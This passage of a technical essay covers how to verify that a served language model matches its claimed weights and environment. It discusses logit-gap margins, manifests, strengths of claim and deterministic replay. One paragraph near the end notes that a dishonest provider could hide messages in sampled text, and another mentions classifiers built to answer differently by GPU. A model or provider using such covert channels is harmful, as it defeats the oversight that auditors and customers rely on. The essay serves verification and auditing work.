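The same reasoning applies to sampling with a shared seed if the software adds noise to the logits and picks the token with the largest sum. The seed gives token $i$ the same noise $g_i$ everywhere, so at temperature $T$ the noise-adjusted score $z_i + T g_i$ varies by no more than $z_i$ does. The top score must therefore still lead by more than $2d$. But the noise can narrow the gap. If the temperature is 1 and the seed gives ACCEPT 0.10 and REJECT 0.22, the first offer's scores become 12.30 and 12.22. The gap is now 0.08, so an offer that met the condition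 under greedy decoding fails it with this seed.

Top-k and top-p filters complicate this. *DiFR* shows that they are usually applied before the noise is added. A token near the filter's cutoff may pass in one environment and not in another, which is a much larger change than $d$. The guarantee therefore holds only if there is no filter or the same tokens pass it in every environment.

### Where the condition helps

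The condition is most likely to hold for short answers. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the gaps of Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16 and found 2,563 of 32,640 below 0.10, or 7.9%. If positions were independent, every gap would be large enough in 44% of ten-token answers and in under 2% of 50-token answers. An agent that writes a paragraph of reasoning before it answers will rarely meet the condition throughout, even if the gap at the final word is large.

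Most of those failures are harmless. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the batch size, the top token differed at only 62 of the 32,640 positions, and the gap was below 0.05 at all of them.

A company can handle the uncertain cases by computing them again in the reference environment. If the gap in the server's normal environment is above $2d$, the reference environment must choose the same token, by the argument above with the two environments exchanged. Otherwise, the server recomputes the answer and uses the reference result. The customer gets the reference answer either way, even if one server recomputes an answer that another server doesn't. Kasa and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on text classifiers. They caught all 44 label changes in data set aside for the test by recomputing 22% of the predictions.

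The guarantee covers which token is chosen, not its probability. Kasa and colleagues found that changing the batch size in BF16 moved one prediction's probability by up to 56.7 percentage points. In FP32, changing it altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.001 points.

This matters if the agent accepts only when it is at least 90% sure. With two answers, a 90% probability corresponds to a logit gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. If the gap can change by up to 0.10, an offer with a gap between 2.10 and 2.30 may fall on different sides of the threshold in different environments. ACCEPT is far ahead of REJECT in all these cases, so the ordinary condition would not flag them.

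Some programs compare whole sentences by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens, which requires an even larger gap. If each of 40 tokens can vary by 0.05, each sentence's total can vary by 2, so two sentences of that length would have to differ by more than 4 for the result to be certain.

### Why $d$ is usually a measurement

The condition is a theorem, but the value of $d$ in it usually comes from tests. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared batches of 1 and 32 on one GPU and recorded how much the gap between the top two tokens changed. In 99.9% of cases, the change was no more than 0.375 in BF16, 0.047 in FP16 and 0.000055 in FP32. These figures are already changes in the gap, so they don't need doubling.

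Neither a percentile nor the largest value in a test is an upper limit. One position in 1,000 may exceed the percentile, and in another FP16 test of the same model the largest change was 0.086. Khan and Kumar R chose a threshold of 0.25 because no output in one of their speculative decoding tests had diverged at a larger gap, but one of the 296 divergences across all their tests had a gap of 0.375.

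Suppose a company checks 30,000 independent positions and never sees a change larger than $d$. At 95% confidence, the true rate of larger changes could still be as high as 3 in 30,000, or one in 10,000. Up to 9.5% of 1,000-token answers could then include at least one such position. The company should report the number of positions as well as $d$, and test the prompts and environments it will use.

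Kasa and colleagues also give a formula for deriving a limit from the model's structure. It multiplies each layer's rounding error by the most that all later layers could enlarge it, then adds up the results. If each layer of a 36-layer model could at most double an error, the formula would multiply the first layer's error by about 34 billion. A limit that large is useless in practice, even if the actual error stays small.

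Möller and colleagues have built image classifiers whose answer on chosen inputs depends on the GPU, so large differences are possible even though differences are usually small. If the developer of the weights might benefit from such a difference, random tests are not enough, and the two parties should agree on a single environment.

### What to put in the manifest

Any value of $d$ applies only to particular environments, so the company has to list them. It can do this in a *manifest*, a file that records everything about a set-up that can affect the output.

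| Part | How to record it | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash | The published files, any adapters, and the converted weights if the server changes their format or compresses them while loading |
| Text handling | Hash | Tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and tool-call parser |
| Input layout | Declare | How the server pads short texts and numbers the tokens' positions |
| Software | Hash | Software image, custom kernels, saved autotuning results and compile cache |
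| Hardware | Declare, and attest if possible | GPU model, driver version, number of GPUs, and how they divide the work in prefill and decode |
| Arithmetic | Declare | Formats of the weights, calculations and KV cache, and the attention backend |
| Decoding | Declare | Temperature, filters, penalties, sampling method, length limit and stopping rules |
| Each request | Log or hash | Prompt token IDs, seed and output |
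| Each forward pass | Log, or name the mode that makes it irrelevant | Batch size, prompt boundaries, reused cache entries and speculative decoding |

The input layout is easy to forget because it doesn't change the text. Many servers add padding so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Some older models, such as GPT-2, learn a separate set of numbers for each position. If the server puts padding before the text and counts it when numbering positions, every real token moves to a later position and the model receives a different input. In Kasa and colleagues' tests of classifiers built on GPT-2, changing the amount of padding changed about one label in five. Qwen3 encodes the distance between tokens instead, and none of its labels changed. More precise arithmetic wouldn't prevent the changes in GPT-2's labels, because they don't come from rounding.

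A company that attaches a benchmark score to its weight hash also has to record how it obtained the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same mathematics test with two limits on answer length. The score was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the lower limit cut off almost every answer. Verma also scored one saved set of answers with three programs that extract the final number, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

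Few researchers publish this much detail. *The Silent Hyperparameter*, which Verma cites, surveyed 9,018 papers in which researchers ran language models on their own machines. Only about 36% of the papers that released no code named the serving program.

The server should write the manifest itself at the time of the run. *SLAI T-Rex* does this at every stage of training and serving, because details such as library versions and the tokenizer's location may change before anyone tries to reconstruct them. For the software image, Hatta recommends *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same program, bit for bit. An auditor can then trace the image's hash to source code that people have read.

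Once the manifest is complete, the company can hash it and publish that hash alongside the weight hash. A later change to any recorded setting will then be visible, even if the weights stay the same.

### Three strengths of claim

The statement "these are my weights" can now become a testable claim. How strong that claim should be depends on what the other party will do with the outputs.

| Strength | Example of a claim | Evidence it needs |
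|---|---|---|
| Same bits | "For the same prompt tokens and seed, every environment in this manifest gives bitwise identical logits and tokens." | Exact replay of randomly chosen records, tests with different batches and cache states, and a proof if one exists |
| Same up to a tested tolerance | "In 30,000 positions from these prompts, no logit in any listed environment differed from the reference by more than 0.05." | Logits for identical text in every listed environment, with separate results for important types of prompt |
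| Same distribution | "With 20,000 answers, this test found no difference from the reference, and it detects 4-bit weights 95% of the time." | Repeated samples from both systems, the false-alarm rate, and the size of difference that the test can detect |

**Same bits** is the easiest claim to refute, since one differing bit is enough if both runs followed the manifest. It suits disputes over a single answer. If the partner says the agent accepted an offer and the company denies it, they can replay the recorded input. The company shouldn't claim same bits if any kernel uses atomic additions, or if the manifest leaves out the batch size and the server has no batch-invariant mode.

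**Same up to a tested tolerance** suits companies that use several types of GPU. A single overall figure isn't enough, because failures may be concentrated in a few types of prompt. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), a kernel's greedy tokens can match the reference for over 98% of all prompts, yet differ for more than a fifth of those in one group. Prompts in that group have small gaps between the logits of the leading tokens, so a small change in the logits is enough to swap their order. For the negotiating agent, offers close to the company's limit could be such a group. If they make up 5% of the tests, and the output changes for 20% of them and for no other tests, overall agreement is still 99%, even though these are the offers for which the decision matters most.

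**Same distribution** is often the only claim an outsider can check, because checking it requires no information about the provider's kernels or batches. A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tests a method in which the provider releases summaries that a verifier compares with those of the original FP16 model. The method reliably detected 8-bit versions of three models. For a fourth, Qwen-1.5B, it detected the 8-bit version only 11% of the time on mathematics and 4% on code, with false alarms held to 1%. A company that makes this claim should therefore report which changes its test can detect in the model it serves.

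Verma distinguishes similar levels, except that the middle level is a stable result on the task, such as the same final answer, rather than a limit on the logits. For many customers, that is easier to understand and closer to what they need. However, it doesn't protect someone who uses the probabilities, and it has to be tested again for each new task.

### Whether only the distribution matters

A language model that samples its answers is random by design, and nobody expects two draws to match. One could therefore argue that bitwise equality is pointless as long as every answer keeps the same probability. This is a good argument for an ordinary chat service. A limit on the logits even gives a limit on how far the probabilities can move. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* proves a result that, when no logit moves by more than $d$, becomes

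$$\text{change in probability} \;\le\; \tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{2T}\right)$$

for any token or set of tokens. With $d = 0.05$ and a temperature of 1, rounding can change the probability of ACCEPT by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The limit is much weaker at lower temperatures, about 24 points at a temperature of 0.1 and 99 points at 0.01. With greedy decoding, one answer has a probability of 100% and all others have zero, so a flip at a near-tie replaces the entire distribution, and no one can dismiss the changed answer by saying the distribution barely changed. Changes can also accumulate over a long text. At 2.5 points per token, the limit reaches 100 points after 40 tokens and no longer rules out any change, although the actual change will usually be far smaller.

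Distribution tests are also poor at finding rare behaviour. If an agent makes no disastrous offer in 3,000 sampled negotiations, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000.

A dishonest provider can choose among many plausible answers, and Cankaya warns that it could use those choices to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Statistical checks can limit how much information gets out this way, but they can't stop it. If the provider has to reproduce the exact tokens from an agreed seed, it no longer has that freedom. Whether the distribution is enough therefore depends on how far the parties trust each other and whether they care about single answers or only the average.

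### Whether determinism makes a model predictable

A fully deterministic model is not necessarily predictable, even though only one output is possible for each prompt once the weights, the environment and the seed are fixed. Someone who knows all three can learn the output in advance by running the model. In the negotiation, a partner with the weights and the complete manifest could try an offer on its own copy before sending it.

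This works only if the partner knows the whole input. The company's agent may also read a private price limit, the day's date or messages from other bidders. If any of these differ from what the partner used, the partner has tested a different prompt. The margin condition doesn't help, because $d$ covers changes in the environment, not the prompt.

Determinism also provides no shortcut for predicting outputs on untested inputs. SHA-256, for example, always gives the same hash for the same file, but the only practical way to find a new file's hash is to compute it. Similarly, 10,000 deterministic tests establish the agent's answers to those 10,000 prompts. They support a forecast about the next prompt only if it resembles the tested ones, and the same is true of tests on a model whose outputs vary.

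Imamura's *attestable audit* shows how a company could attach test results to a hash without revealing the file behind it. A public testing program runs inside protected hardware and signs a report containing the file's hash, the test settings and the results. Imamura's prototype checks Python code for security problems, but the design can also take model weights as input. The company could still run many audits and publish only the good ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which tests they require.

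Determinism lets engineers repeat a known case. If the agent accepts a terrible offer, they can replay the exact input, look for the cause, and check whether a change fixes it. If the answer differs after the change, they can attribute the difference to that change, because nothing else varied.
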